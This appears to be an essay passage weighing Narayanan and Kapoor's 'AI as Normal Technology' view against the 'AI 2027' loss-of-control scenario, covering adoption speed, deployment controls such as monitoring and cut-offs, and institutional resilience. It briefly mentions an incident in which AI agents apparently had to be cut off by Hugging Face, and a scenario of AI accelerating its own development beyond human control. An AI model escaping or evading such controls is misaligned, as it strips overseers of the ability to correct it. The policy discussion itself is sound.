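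If AI spreads at a similar speed, people will have time to find faults while the stakes are still limited. Courts will decide who pays, insurers and regulators will learn what goes wrong, and companies will drop systems that cause expensive mistakes. Self-driving cars support this view. After one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and its owner later stopped funding the service.

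Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control depends mostly on how people deploy a system. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens quotes their view that keeping control of AI requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. *AI as Normal Technology* describes methods familiar from other fields: auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system only the access it needs. A bank can limit how much a trader bets without understanding the trader's mind, and a company could similarly use an AI agent it doesn't fully trust if the agent can't reach anything important.

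*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't claim to know that catastrophe is unlikely, and its summary says it doesn't try to estimate the probability. It recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and argues that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up meant to clear up misunderstandings, compares this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and people lose control of it.

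### Is adoption really slow?

Some of the evidence on adoption seems to count against the sceptics. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI spread faster in the United States than the internet or the personal computer, and that the share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. They also cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment. Both findings fit Narayanan's distinction, because a person can start using a chatbot in a day, while a hospital may need years to reorganise around one.

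The argument that slow adoption gives society time to adapt to AI products is weakest for the developers themselves, because slow adoption elsewhere doesn't limit what they do on their own computers. They don't have to wait for a hospital to change its procedures or a regulator to approve a product. Anthropic reports that Claude took the lead in much more of its research within six months, and OpenAI's main model in the July incident never reached the market.

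A sceptic could answer that a system inside one company still has to get past everyone else's defences to do lasting harm. Hugging Face, for example, cut the agents off without knowing whose they were. This is evidence of resilience, but it comes from one incident that ended before the agents had done much damage.

### Would ordinary institutions adapt?

Past accidents give a further reason for doubt. Aircraft were a normal technology by 2018, yet an experienced regulator let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first fatal crash. If control over AI depends mostly on how it is deployed, careless deployment is one of the main ways to lose it. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend also need people to maintain them and respond to alarms.

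Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience suggests that institutions don't have to prevent every failure, as long as they survive failures and learn from them. Flying became very safe through a long series of accidents that ordinary institutions handled imperfectly. Organisational failure is also a reason to distrust some proposed safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting access to AI because, if governments let only a few companies hold the most capable systems, a mistake or an abuse at one of them could affect everyone.

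This is a strong objection to concentrating AI in a few companies, but a weak one to inspections or incident reports, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose. In November 2025 they published a joint article with the *AI 2027* team. Both groups agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that transparency, audits and reporting are useful. They also agreed that if AI could soon do nearly everything people can, it would not be a normal technology.

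They still disagree about whether society could recover from the worst failures. The history of aviation can't settle that, because no air crash ever made it harder to ground the remaining aircraft.
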